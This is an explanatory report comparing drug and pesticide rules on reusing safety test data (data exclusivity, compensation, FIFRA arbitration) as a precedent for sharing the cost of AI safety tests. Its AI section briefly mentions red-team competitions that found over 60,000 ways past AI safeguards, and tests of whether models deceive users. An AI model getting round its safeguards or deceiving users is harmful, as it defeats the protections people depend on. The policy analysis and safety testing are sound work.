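# Sharing the cost of safety tests: drug and chemical rules as a precedent for AI

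## What is safety test data, and who can use it?

Safety test data means the results and records of tests that show how safe a product is. A company that wants to sell a new drug or pesticide must normally give this data to a government regulator first, and it pays for the tests itself. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, puts the cost of testing one new pesticide ingredient for health and environmental effects at about €21.5 million. If a second company then wants to sell the same ingredient, the results apply to its product too, and reusing them costs nothing. The law has to specify whether the second company may benefit from them, and on what terms.

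The originator is the company that first paid for the tests and submitted them to the regulator. A follower is a company that later brings out the same or a similar product. What followers owe originators has also begun to matter for artificial intelligence, because leading AI developers run extensive safety tests and their competitors release comparable models some months later.

### Why one test can serve many companies

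Any number of companies can use a finding about whether a pesticide harms people without using it up. Diependaele, Cockbain and Sterckx (2016) write in *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* that once trials prove a drug is safe and effective, everyone knows that equivalent drugs will be too, and they call such knowledge a public good. In the strict economic sense, a public good must also be something nobody can be prevented from using, like street lighting. Test data fits that half of the definition badly, because a company can lock its laboratory records away and the law can forbid a regulator to act on what it already knows.

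Free-riding means taking a benefit that others paid for without sharing the cost. One complaint is that this is unfair. Drug industry groups call a generic company's use of the original trials unjust enrichment. Diependaele and colleagues reply that people rely on the earlier efforts of others in every part of life, and that the trials already allowed the company that ran them to reach the market first. They argue that even if the generic company's advantage were unfair, a payment would correct the unfairness without keeping that company off the market, but they do not conclude that generic companies owe such a payment.

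The other complaint is about incentives, and it applies even if nobody has behaved badly. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in ideas than society would like because others can copy them, as *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) recounts. Likewise, a company that expects rivals to use its tests for free may test less or drop the product. This matters less if the company has another way to earn its money back, such as a patent or a long head start.

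The crudest remedy for free-riding is to make every company run its own tests. That wastes money, and with drugs it also puts patients at risk. Diependaele and colleagues point out that early trials give a drug to healthy volunteers, and that the next phase looks for the right dose partly by giving some patients a wrong one. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* identified 983 trials in mainland China that compared a routine treatment for a severe kind of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment. In 775 of them, researchers began or continued recruiting patients a year after clinical guidelines had made the treatment routine, so patients in the comparison groups went without it. The study does not trace those trials to data laws, so its figures cannot measure the harm such laws do. A small point in favor of repeat trials, which Reichman (2009) mentions in a footnote to *Rethinking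 the Role of Clinical Trial Data in International Intellectual Property Law*, is that they may supply medicine to patients who could not otherwise afford it.

Much of the burden of testing chemicals falls on laboratory animals. Under an arrangement called Mutual Acceptance of Data, OECD countries accept one another's chemical tests if the laboratories followed common standards. The OECD estimates that this saves about €309 million a year and credits it with sparing tens of thousands of animals. Those savings come from countries no longer repeating one another's tests. Stopping companies from duplicating tests requires a separate rule about who may use whose results.

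### Reliance and access

A follower can benefit from a test without reading the results. With generic drugs, for example, the originator files its trial results with the regulator, and the follower files evidence of bioequivalence, meaning that its copy reaches the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and to nearly the same extent as the original. Because the regulator already knows that the original is safe and effective, it concludes that the copy is too. When a regulator accepts an earlier company's tests in support of a later company's product, this is called reliance. Reichman notes that both American and European law use the word for what the drug agency does, whether or not the follower has seen the data.

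Diependaele and colleagues describe a range of ways a follower can use an originator's data. At one end, the follower submits the originator's data to the regulator. At the other end, it only asks the regulator to rely on that data. The regulator may then go back to the originator's file, or it may rely only on the fact that it, or another country's regulator, once received enough evidence.

A law can restrict reliance on test data or access to it without restricting both. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, obliges governments to protect certain undisclosed test data against "unfair commercial use" and, in a separate sentence, against disclosure. Boulet, Garrison and 't Hoen (2019) argue in *Data Exclusivity in the European Union* that a regulator may still consult the data when it assesses a copy of a drug, because a public agency doing its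 job is not using the data commercially. The drug industry and the US government read the same words as a ban on reliance for a period. Even when a government publishes trial results for anyone to read, a law may forbid the regulator to rely on them to approve a competitor's drug. Diependaele and colleagues suspect that this is one reason the industry has pressed for such laws as trial results become public.

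### Four possible rules

An invented example helps to compare the options. A product has no patent, will sell for ten years, and needs safety tests that cost €20 million. Before the cost of tests, a company with the market to itself earns €6 million a year. If a second company (the follower) competes with it, prices fall and each earns €1.5 million a year. For simplicity, testing takes no time, and the follower is ready to sell as soon as the rule allows.

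| Rule | What the follower must do | Years with two sellers | Originator's profit (€ million) | Follower's profit (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests | Repeat the tests for €20 million | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Free reliance | Nothing | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| Exclusivity | Wait four years | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Compensation | Pay half the cost, €10 million | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If each company must run its own tests, the follower would spend €20 million to earn €15 million, so it stays out of the market and the originator keeps a monopoly. Reichman describes the same outcome for real drugs, where a generic company is free in principle to run its own trials but, without a patent, could not charge enough to recover their cost.

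Free reliance is best for buyers if the product exists, but here it would not, because an originator that foresaw a loss of €5 million would never pay for the tests. That result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the originator had two years alone on the market before the follower arrived, it would make a profit of €4 million instead. Anyone who argues that free-riding makes legal protection necessary therefore has to show that the natural head start is too short.

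Exclusivity, short for data exclusivity, is a fixed period in which the regulator may not let followers rely on the originator's tests without the originator's consent. It makes the tests worth paying for, but buyers in the example pay monopoly prices for four years. Data compensation lets the follower enter the market at once if it pays the originator. In the example, any payment between €5 million and €15 million leaves neither company with a loss. In practice, the United States and the European Union make generic drug companies wait, while American pesticide law combines the two rules, with a waiting period followed by a period in which followers pay.

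### Consent, or take and pay

Lawyers describe the choice between waiting and paying in more general terms, which come from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. The law first decides who has an entitlement, meaning whose interest prevails when two people want incompatible things, and then decides how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a value that a court or other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Both rules can apply to the same house. A neighbour can buy it only if the owner agrees to sell, but the government can take it for a public purpose and pay for it.

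Data exclusivity works as a property rule while it lasts. The follower must either get the originator's permission, which *The Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (2006) calls a "right of reference", or else repeat the tests or wait. Compensation is a liability rule, which Reichman calls a "take and pay" rule. Under free reliance, the originator has no right to stop the regulator from relying on the data.

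Judging by the invented numbers, the two companies would often fail to strike a bargain if the originator had a veto. If the veto lasted all ten years, the originator would make €40 million alone. With a competitor it would lose €5 million before any payment, so it would demand at least €45 million for its consent. The follower could not offer more than the €15 million it expects to earn. Competition would cut the companies' joint earnings from €60 million to €30 million. Buyers would gain from the lower prices, but they take no part in the negotiation.

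A liability rule removes the veto by allowing the taker to compel the transfer and pay damages without negotiating first, as *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, explains. An authority then has to set the price, which Calabresi and Melamed describe as an additional stage of state intervention. The authority can get the price wrong. In the example, any price below €5 million would again leave the originator with a loss and no reason to test.

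### AI safety tests

Developers test AI models for safety in three main ways. Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do for someone who wants to cause harm. An uplift study, for example, compares how well people perform a task such as planning a biological attack with and without the model's help. Safeguard tests check whether users can get round the protections meant to block such help. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the defences of 19 AI systems (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). Behaviour tests, which *Safe for Whom?* (2025) calls propensity evaluations, examine how a model tends to act, such as whether it deceives its users.

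Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports all three kinds, and the company's own staff ran most of the tests. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it released the general version with safeguards against such use. Such findings are less settled than the results of a standard chemical test. Casper and colleagues warn that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

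Companies that follow the leading AI developers raise the same question as generic drug makers because they arrive soon afterwards and face many of the same risks. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects that lessons from the leading systems can inform tests and safeguards for less capable models that encounter similar risks later. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to competitors. This is an inference from the economics of research in general, and nobody has measured the shortfall.

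Developers and governments can also keep AI test data to themselves. According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, Britain's government testing body, had examined more than 30 models before its first public report on trends, and until then had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Some secrecy is meant to protect safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share. The drug precedent suggests one way to handle this, since a regulator could in principle rely on one company's sensitive data to assess a competitor's product without showing the competitor the data. But a generic drug contains the same active substance as the original, while two companies' AI models are not the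 same in this way.

### An early proposal

In a post on a personal blog, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, Leigh Dodds (2020) took chemical law as a model for AI. Dodds drew on REACH, the EU's chemicals law, under which companies that register the same substance share test data and costs, largely to avoid repeating animal tests. Dodds also drew on the American practice of data compensation, in which disputes over the fee for using data go to arbitration.

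The post suggested similar duties for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles. Companies would register their systems, test them under agreed protocols and document their safety to agreed standards. They would share data, perhaps through a data trust (an institution that manages data for several parties), and split the cost of collecting it and testing standard models. After some years they might have to let others reuse their trained models, much as other manufacturers are eventually allowed to make a medicine. Only part of this concerns safety test data. Dodds also wanted companies to pool their training data, and reusing a trained model is more like making a drug after its patent expires than relying on a test file.

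Dodds called the post a thought experiment rather than a detailed proposal, and raised several reservations in it. Hazardous-substance rules never had to deal with data protection, and a duty to share might encourage companies to collect data that society would rather restrict. Dodds added that some uses of AI might deserve a ban instead of a registration scheme, and that shared data and models might lose their value with age, so someone would have to keep paying to renew them. Dodds's last reservation was that the scheme suits AI systems with similar data requirements, and that there may be few of those. This weakens the analogy most, because chemists can establish whether two companies sell the same substance, while the post offers no comparable test for two AI systems.

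## How do generic drugs rely on the originator's trials?

Until 1984, American law gave generic drug companies little chance to rely on originators' trials. Since then, generic companies have relied on those trials without paying, but only after a waiting period set by law. Europe adopted a similar rule in 1987.

### Copying a drug after 1962

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Anyone who later copied the drug had to meet the same standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated the originator's trial results as a trade secret with no time limit, as the legal scholar Cynthia Ho recounts in *Beyond Traditional IP*.

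The Congressional Research Service reports in *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* (2017) that generic companies could sometimes file a "paper" application, which cited published studies in place of new trials. But many drugs had no suitable published studies, and the FDA sometimes asked for more work on safety questions that had come up since it approved the original. Some companies therefore had to prove the safety of products chemically identical to ones already on sale.

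Most generic makers did not try to repeat the originator's tests. Ho cites a count of 150 drugs that had no generic version after their patents expired, because the cost kept competitors away.

### The 1984 bargain

The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, gave generic companies a cheaper route to approval. The originator first files a New Drug Application containing its laboratory and animal studies and its trials in patients, and lists the patents that a copy would infringe. If the FDA approves the drug and its active ingredient is new, then for five years after approval the agency may not accept a generic application that relies on those trials.

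The generic company can prepare during the waiting period. Making a patented drug normally infringes the patent, but the Act exempts batches made for the tests that approval requires. Once the period ends, the company files an Abbreviated New Drug Application. It must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and is bioequivalent to it, and that it can manufacture the product to a consistent quality. It can rely on the originator's trials for safety and effectiveness.

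The application must also address each patent on the originator's list. The generic company can wait for a patent to expire, or argue that the patent is invalid or that its product does not infringe it. If the originator sues over such a challenge, the FDA generally has to withhold approval for 30 months, unless a court rules for the generic company sooner. Ho writes that this generally caused an undue delay of two years or more.

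Besides the waiting period and the patent list, the Act gave originators longer patents to make up for time lost to FDA review. Generic competition still grew. According to figures Ho cites, only two of the thirteen top drugs had a generic competitor within a year of patent expiry before the Act, while a decade after it eleven drugs had one within two years. The longer time limit in the second figure exaggerates the change, but the rise from two to eleven is too large for that to explain all of it.

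Congress also created a route for products that differ somewhat from the original, such as those in a new dosage form. The Congressional Research Service calls it a hybrid. The application contains full reports on safety and effectiveness, but some of the studies belong to other companies that haven't given permission to use them. The applicant can rely on those studies where they still apply and run its own where its product differs.

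### A bioequivalence study in numbers

In a typical bioequivalence study, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both the original drug and the generic, in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to clear the body. Staff take repeated blood samples after each dose and use them to calculate the drug's peak concentration and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of concentration over time.

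For both quantities, analysts calculate the ratio of the generic's result to the original's. The usual rule is that the 90% confidence interval for this ratio must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. A confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance differences in a small group of volunteers. The upper limit is 125% rather than 120% because analysts work with logarithms of the ratio. On that scale, a generic with 80% of the original's exposure is as far from equality as one with 125%, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25.

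Suppose that in a study of 24 volunteers, average exposure to the generic is 95% of exposure to the original, and the standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary from study to study, is 0.057 on the natural logarithm scale. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051. For a study of this size and design, the 90% interval extends 1.717 standard errors, or 0.098, on either side. It therefore runs from −0.149 to 0.047, which converts back to ratios of 86% to 105%. The generic passes on exposure, but it must also pass on peak concentration.

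| Invented study | Volunteers | Average ratio | Standard error | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close copy | 24 | 95% | 0.057 | 86–105% | Pass |
| Weaker copy | 24 | 85% | 0.057 | 77–94% | Fail |
| Close copy of a drug with erratic absorption | 24 | 95% | 0.124 | 77–118% | Fail |
| The same erratic drug, larger study | 48 | 95% | 0.088 | 82–110% | Pass |

A generic can fail even when its average is inside the limits, as the weaker copy in the table does with an average of 85%. The rule therefore doesn't permit a generic to be 20% weaker than the original, although people sometimes read it that way. The erratic drug fails in the smaller study because the data are too noisy to rule out a large difference, and its maker can fix that by recruiting more people.

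A bioequivalence study supplies no new evidence that the drug is safe. If the original trials missed a dangerous side effect, the generic will have it too, and the study will not reveal it. The method also works only if the follower can make the same substance. Biologics, medicines made from living cells or other biological material, are often too complex to copy exactly. A follower makes a "biosimilar" instead, and regulators ask for more evidence that the remaining differences do not matter.

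### What the generic company saves

*Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, 2015–2016* (Moore et al., 2018) estimated a median cost of $19 million across 138 pivotal trials, the main trials on which an approval rests. In *Emerging Health Care Issues* (2009), the US Federal Trade Commission put the whole cost of developing an ordinary generic at $1 million to $5 million, but expected a biosimilar to cost $100 million to $200 million. Most of the saving from relying on the originator's trials can therefore disappear when the follower cannot make an identical product.

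The median cost of a single pivotal trial understates what an originator spends, because a drug may need more than one such trial, smaller trials come first, and most drugs that enter trials fail. Talha Syed's *Does Pharma Need Patents?* (2025) reports that only one in five to ten wins approval, and that trials make up about 70% of development costs in the studies the industry prefers. Reichman cites estimates that a company may need to recover as much as $1 billion in trial costs from each successful new drug, once failures are included. Drug development costs are bitterly disputed, and the higher figures depend heavily on how one counts failures.

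Generic companies have to wait for the data exclusivity period and any patents to end, but they contribute nothing to these costs. The application fee of more than $300,000 that each pays the FDA funds the agency's work. The originator has to recover the cost of its trials from the higher prices that patients, insurers and governments pay while it has no generic competitor.

### The American waiting periods

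American law contains 16 separate exclusivities for drugs by the Congressional Research Service's count. Four of them matter most here.

| Product | Period | What the FDA may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Drug with a new active ingredient ("new chemical entity") | 5 years | Accept an application that relies on the originator's trials |
| Known drug with certain new clinical studies | 3 years | Approve a copy for the use or form that the studies supported |
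| Orphan drug, for a rare disease | 7 years | Approve the same drug for the same disease |
| Biologic | 12 years | Approve a biosimilar that relies on the original |

In practice, the originator is protected for longer than five years, because the FDA cannot begin its review of a generic until the five-year period is over. If the review takes two years, the originator gets seven years of protection. A generic company that challenges a patent may file after four years. Followers of biologics may also file after four years, but the FDA cannot approve their products until twelve years have passed.

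The three-year period is much narrower. The applicant must have conducted or sponsored new studies in humans that were essential to the approval. If the studies support a new use for an old drug, the FDA can still approve generics for the old uses. A company can get several of these periods by adding new uses over the life of a drug.

Orphan exclusivity blocks even a competitor that has paid for its own trials, unless the originator consents or cannot supply enough of the drug. The aim is to make a small market worth entering. In the other three cases, the protection covers the originator's data, so a follower could in principle avoid the wait by repeating the tests. Few could afford to, so the distinction makes little practical difference to most companies.

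### The European periods and the 2026 reform

The EU's current rule is known as 8+2+1. For eight years after the original drug is approved, a generic application may not refer to the originator's trials. For another two years, regulators may process and approve the generic, but its maker may not sell it. The originator gets one more year if, during the first eight, it wins approval for a new use with a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2025), called this maximum of eleven years the longest such protection in the world.

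A new law will change these periods. The European Parliament gave it final approval on 25 November 2026, and it enters into force on 23 December. Most of it will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed a larger change, which would have cut the eight years of data protection to six and offered extensions to companies that met public goals such as launching a drug in every member state. Industry resisted strongly, according to *EU Pharma Package*, by another law firm, CMS. The final compromise keeps the eight years and reduces the two years of market protection to one. Companies can add up to two more years, so the ordinary maximum is still eleven (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut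 costs*, 2026).

According to HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), a company can still earn one of the extra years for a new use with a significant clinical benefit. It can earn the other for a drug that meets an unmet medical need, or for a drug with a new active substance if the company meets further conditions. Normally it must have compared the drug in trials with a suitable existing treatment. It must also either have tested effectiveness in more than one member state or have applied for approval in the EU first, or within 90 days of applying elsewhere. If a comparison is not feasible, the company must meet both of the other conditions. Regulators can therefore reward a better trial with a longer wait for generics. The trial is better because doctors learn more from a comparison with an existing treatment than from one with a placebo.

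Companies that develop certain antibiotics against resistant infections can also earn a voucher for an extra year of data protection. They may use it themselves or sell it to the maker of another drug, which can bring that drug's total protection to twelve years. To limit the cost, the law bars use of the voucher on other drugs whose annual EU sales exceeded €490 million in any of their first four years.

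Generics may not arrive a full year earlier under the new basic period. Crowell & Moring pointed out during the negotiations that approving a generic takes about 18 months on average. A generic company that files at the end of year eight would therefore start selling after nine and a half years, although the law would allow sales after nine. The old periods will still cover drugs whose makers apply before the new rules take effect, so the first generics to benefit will probably appear around 2038.

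### Exclusivity and patents

Patents and data exclusivity often protect the same drug at the same time, but they reward different things. A patent rewards an invention, which the applicant must show is new and not obvious, and the applicant must publish how it works. The originator gets data exclusivity automatically when the drug is approved, without having to publish anything in return. Competitors can ask a court to strike down a weak patent, but Ho notes that they generally cannot challenge data exclusivity for a drug that regulators consider safe and effective.

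Patents and data exclusivity also differ in who enforces them. A patent owner must sue an infringer, while the regulator enforces data exclusivity by refusing the generic's application. This is cheaper for the originator, but European law leaves it unclear what happens if a regulator approves a generic too early. Crowell & Moring complained that the proposed reform did not specify this, and cited a 2015 German ruling that suggests there may be no penalty.

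For most American drugs, patents block competitors for longer than data exclusivity does. Ho puts the effective life of a patent after approval at about twelve years, compared with five years of data exclusivity. The arthritis drug Humira is a biologic that the FDA approved in 2002. Twelve years of exclusivity from that date would have ended in 2014. The main patent expired in 2016, but Humira's maker held more than 100 patents on other aspects of the drug, and American biosimilars did not go on sale until 2023.

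Data exclusivity matters most when a drug has no patent, when a court has struck the patent down, or when testing took so long that little of the patent's life remains. Europe adopted its rule partly because Spain and Portugal then gave patents on methods of making drugs but not on the drugs themselves. Exclusivity can also undermine compulsory licences, which governments issue to let another company make a patented product without the owner's consent. Most countries can issue these licences, but Ho finds that most have no matching exception to data exclusivity. The regulator may then not be allowed to approve the licensed company's drug.

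### Does exclusivity lead to more drugs?

Gaessler and Wagner (2022), in *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs*, studied what happens when a drug loses its patent while still in development. Such a drug can still expect data exclusivity after approval, but usually less time without generic competition. Because less promising drugs may also have weaker patents, the study used a statistical method designed to separate the effect of losing a patent from the effect of the drug's quality. It found that expecting less time without generic competition made a drug less likely to reach the market. The effect came mostly from patents lost early in development and from drugs developed by large companies.

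That is good evidence that drug companies respond to how long they expect to be alone on the market. It is weaker evidence for data exclusivity, because the change in protection came from patents. It also cannot show whether the companies would have continued if followers had owed them money instead.

*The Benefits from Giving Makers of Conventional "Small Molecule" Drugs Longer Exclusivity over Clinical Trial Data* (Goldman et al., 2011) used a simulation to estimate the effect of extending the American data exclusivity period from five years to twelve. The model predicted 228 extra drug approvals between 2020 and 2060 and a 1.7-month increase in life expectancy. These projections depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly research responds to revenue and how much the extra drugs would improve health.

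The costs are easier to see in countries that adopted exclusivity under trade agreements. Ho cites a study of Ukraine in which several kinds of extra protection, including longer patents, delayed generics by more than a year on average. That figure does not isolate the delay due to data exclusivity. Ho also reports that existing data show no positive effect of data exclusivity on economic development in poorer countries, despite industry claims that it would attract investment. A small country's exclusivity adds little to a company's worldwide revenue, so it probably has little influence on research, but the country's patients still pay the higher prices.

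The research therefore gives some support to the incentive argument in large, rich markets but very little in small, poor ones. None of these studies compares waiting with payment, the comparison that matters most when designing a new system.

### Does trial data need protection of its own?

Syed makes the fullest case for protecting trial data, and combines it with a case against drug patents. Making a new medicine produces two kinds of knowledge: knowledge of a chemical or biological compound, and knowledge that the compound is safe and effective in people. Only about one candidate in a thousand reaches clinical trials, so finding a compound takes many cheap attempts, which suits many researchers searching independently. Testing the compound in people is far more likely to succeed but costs far more, so duplicating that work is wasteful.

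Syed argues that the first kind of knowledge needs no more protection than inventions in other industries, where secrecy and a head start are often enough. Trial data is different because the government makes originators run expensive trials and then lets imitators benefit from the results, which creates an unusually wide gap between the cost of inventing and the cost of copying. Patents close this gap badly because they reward the compound regardless of how much testing it needed. Syed would phase out drug patents and give drugs a revised form of exclusivity, with more protection for the most valuable research.

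The argument for tailoring is based on a review of 2,872 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2023, excluding four years with poor data. Almost 70% were secondary products rather than new primary drugs, and the FDA had rated 86% of these secondary products as no significant advance. Syed therefore considers the patent protection for about 60% of all approvals probably out of proportion to what the drugs added.

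Reichman also starts from the high cost of trials, but opposes exclusive rights over trial data. Drug companies already have twenty-year patents, which are commonly defended as covering the losses from failed trials. A separate right over the data pays for the same losses again. Reichman calls it a "backdoor" form of intellectual property, because it can keep generics away after a patent has expired or failed in court, and can protect minor variations that would not deserve a patent. Reichman also doubts that investment alone should earn an exclusive right modelled on patents.

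Reichman also questions the quality of the data. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug will lose the money if the trials go badly, so it has a reason to present the results as favourably as it can. Reichman lists cases in which companies played down or held back unfavourable findings. Neither exclusivity nor paying the originator would remove this incentive. Reichman prefers publicly funded trials.

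Ho adds that exclusivity does not improve the trials, since a company must run them to sell the drug, even in countries that offer no exclusivity. This is true of drugs that a company has already decided to develop, but it leaves out those that a company abandons because it sees no way to recover the cost of testing. Syed's argument is stronger for an unpatented drug with expensive trials, but Reichman is right that the second layer of protection is hard to justify for a drug with many years of patent life left.

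Both critics object to having patents and exclusivity at once, and they disagree mainly about which to remove. Syed establishes that whoever pays for trials needs some way to recover the cost. Payments from companies that later rely on the trials could also provide this.

### Payment in trade negotiations

Governments considered such a payment in the late 1980s, during the trade talks that led to the TRIPS agreement. The United States proposed that governments could use trade secrets that companies had to submit to them for a competitor's benefit only if the owner had consented, had received the reasonable value of the use, or had already had a reasonable period of exclusive use. The proposal would have let a country choose a liability rule for drug trials. Reichman considers it an early version of cost sharing and its disappearance a missed opportunity.

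By 1990 the negotiators were working on a draft that would have barred reliance on the originator's data without its agreement for a reasonable time, generally at least five years. They dropped that provision too. The final text, Article 39.3, applies when a government requires undisclosed test data before it will approve a drug or farm chemical containing a new chemical entity, and the data took considerable effort to produce. It bans "unfair commercial use" of the data but specifies neither a number of years nor a payment.

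Critics of exclusivity see the missing sentence as evidence against the US government's view that TRIPS requires a waiting period. A country that let followers rely on the data for a fair price could reasonably argue that the use was not unfair, since the originator would be paid.

The United States had more success in other agreements. The North American Free Trade Agreement, which it negotiated with Canada and Mexico in 1992, normally protected the originator's trial data for at least five years. After TRIPS, American negotiators sought similar or stronger terms in agreements with individual countries. Reichman writes that these terms could keep generics off a market for five to fifteen years even where the originator had no patent, and that few governments were willing to risk losing trade concessions by refusing them. In 2007, Congress forced the negotiators to soften their demands on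 Colombia, Panama and Peru somewhat.

A trade agreement that South Korea signed in 2005 with the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) did include payment. It requires each country to stop later applicants from relying on the originator's undisclosed data for "an adequate number of years". Alternatively, a country may let them rely on the data if the originator is "adequately compensated". Switzerland is home to some of the world's largest drug companies, so its agreement to this clause suggests that the industry could accept payment in at least some circumstances.

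The clause gives no formula for adequate compensation and names no body to settle disputes about it. Korea's later agreement with the United States, in force since 2012, requires at least five years of exclusivity for new drugs, which leaves Korea little room to use compensation instead. Article 39.3 also covers farm chemicals, and the United States had by then spent decades making followers pay to rely on the originator's data for those.

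## How do US pesticide rules make later sellers pay for tests?

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a later seller must normally wait ten years before it can rely on the original company's tests of a new pesticide ingredient. It must then offer to pay for any of those tests that are less than fifteen years old. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides for sale but does not decide how much the later seller pays. The two companies negotiate the amount, and private arbitrators decide if they cannot agree. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1978, after a simpler rule based on payment had failed.

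### The 1972 scheme and why it stalled

When FIFRA was passed in 1947, it had no rule about reusing test data. Officials seem to have used one company's tests to register another's product, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

When Congress rewrote the pesticide law in 1972, two Senate committees disagreed about whether the EPA could use one company's test data to approve a competitor's product. One wanted to forbid this unless the first company consented, and the other wanted to let the EPA use the data freely. Coll (1986) traces the dispute in *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*. The trade association of the large manufacturers argued that nobody would pay for tests that competitors could use to sell the same product. The acting Attorney General replied that exclusive rights would shield the first company from competition.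 Congress compromised by letting the EPA rely on the first company's data if the later seller offered "reasonable compensation". The EPA would set the amount if the companies could not agree.

The compromise exempted trade secrets, which the EPA could not use to review a follower's application without the originator's consent. The EPA took "trade secrets" to mean mainly formulas and manufacturing processes. Originators sued, and several courts held that safety test results could be trade secrets too. Because companies usually keep their results secret, the rulings meant the EPA could use very little of the test data it had on file to review followers' applications.

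The EPA could not work out how to set the price later sellers should pay for tests. A consultant it hired to devise a formula advised against having one. The agency still drafted a few factors to consider, but withdrew them after heavy criticism. "We frankly don't know how to do it," the director of its pesticide office told Congress in 1977.

In 1978 Congress removed health, safety and environmental data from the trade-secret exception and had arbitrators set the price of using the data. Large manufacturers got ten years of exclusive use of their data on new ingredients. An association of smaller companies accepted this partly because the deal also provided for sharing the cost of tests that the EPA demanded for existing products. The EPA and the Justice Department opposed exclusivity because it would reduce competition.

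The ten years gave originators more than Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped negotiate the final text, suggested. He defended the period as generally shorter than a patent and largely confined to chemicals that companies could patent anyway. But a pesticide took 14 to 22 years to develop, according to findings that the Supreme Court cited, and an American patent lasted 17 years at the time, so the patent might have little time left when the product went on sale.

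### What followers can use, and when

The EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* divides test data into three classes.

| Class | Main contents | What the follower needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Tests for the first registration of a new active ingredient, and for uses added to it, until ten years after that registration | The originator's written permission |
| Compensable | Other company tests submitted within the past fifteen years | An offer to pay |
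| Free | Older tests, published studies and government studies | Neither permission nor an offer |

Followers need the originator's permission to use its tests for ten years after the EPA registers the product, and must then offer to pay until fifteen years after the originator submitted the tests. If an originator submits its tests in January 2010 and the EPA registers the product in January 2012, followers need permission until January 2022 and must then offer to pay until January 2025. The two-year review shortens the paying period from five years to three.

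If the same originator submits a study for a new crop in January 2018, exclusivity for that study also ends in January 2022, but followers must offer to pay for it until January 2033. A follower may therefore owe money for recent studies long after the original ones are free.

Since 1996, originators have been able to extend their ten years of exclusivity by adding minor uses, such as treatments for crops that few farmers grow. They get one extra year for every three minor uses, up to three extra years. The EPA must register these uses within seven years of the first registration, and each must meet a further condition, such as a shortage of effective alternatives. The agency can shorten or end the extension if the company does not market the product for those uses. A company that adds a minor use after the ordinary period expires can get a separate ten years, but only for data that relate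 solely to that use.

If the government helped pay for a study, the originating company cannot have exclusive use of it and can claim compensation only for the privately funded part.

### One follower's application

In 1996 a company called Griffin applied to sell products containing the insecticide malathion. It relied on 118 studies that another company, Cheminova, had already submitted. The US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on the resulting dispute in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002).

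An applicant in Griffin's position can cite all the relevant data in the EPA's files or select particular studies. Citing everything takes less time for the applicant to prepare and for the EPA to check, but the law firm Taft warns in *Think Before You Cite* that the applicant may end up paying for redundant studies. An applicant that selects studies must list every data requirement for its product and meet each one with its own study, with another company's or, in some cases, by showing that nobody has submitted such a study. Applicants can also combine the methods, citing everything on file for some requirements and selecting studies for the rest.

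The applicant must then offer to pay the originator and certify to the EPA that it has made the offer. The offer doesn't have to include an amount. Griffin, for example, sent six letters promising to pay whatever FIFRA required. Cheminova could not refuse to let the EPA use the studies, because they no longer had exclusive-use protection.

If the companies have not agreed on a price, or on a way to set one, within 90 days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. The EPA doesn't wait for the outcome before registering a product. It registered Griffin's products in 1998, and Griffin began selling them three years before it knew what the data would cost.

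The arbitration took about 18 months. After six months of exchanging evidence, the companies presented 16 witnesses to a panel of three arbitrators over 11 days. Griffin argued that it should pay less because it had a smaller market share, and that a fire at a supplier's plant in Mexico had reduced its ability to make malathion products. Cheminova answered that Griffin had an equal opportunity to compete. In June 2001 the panel ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090, or about $112,000 per study, plus interest.

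Early registration is valuable to a later seller, but it exposes the seller to a bill it cannot know in advance. Taft advises companies to estimate that bill before they cite any test data, since a product with thin profits may not earn enough to cover it.

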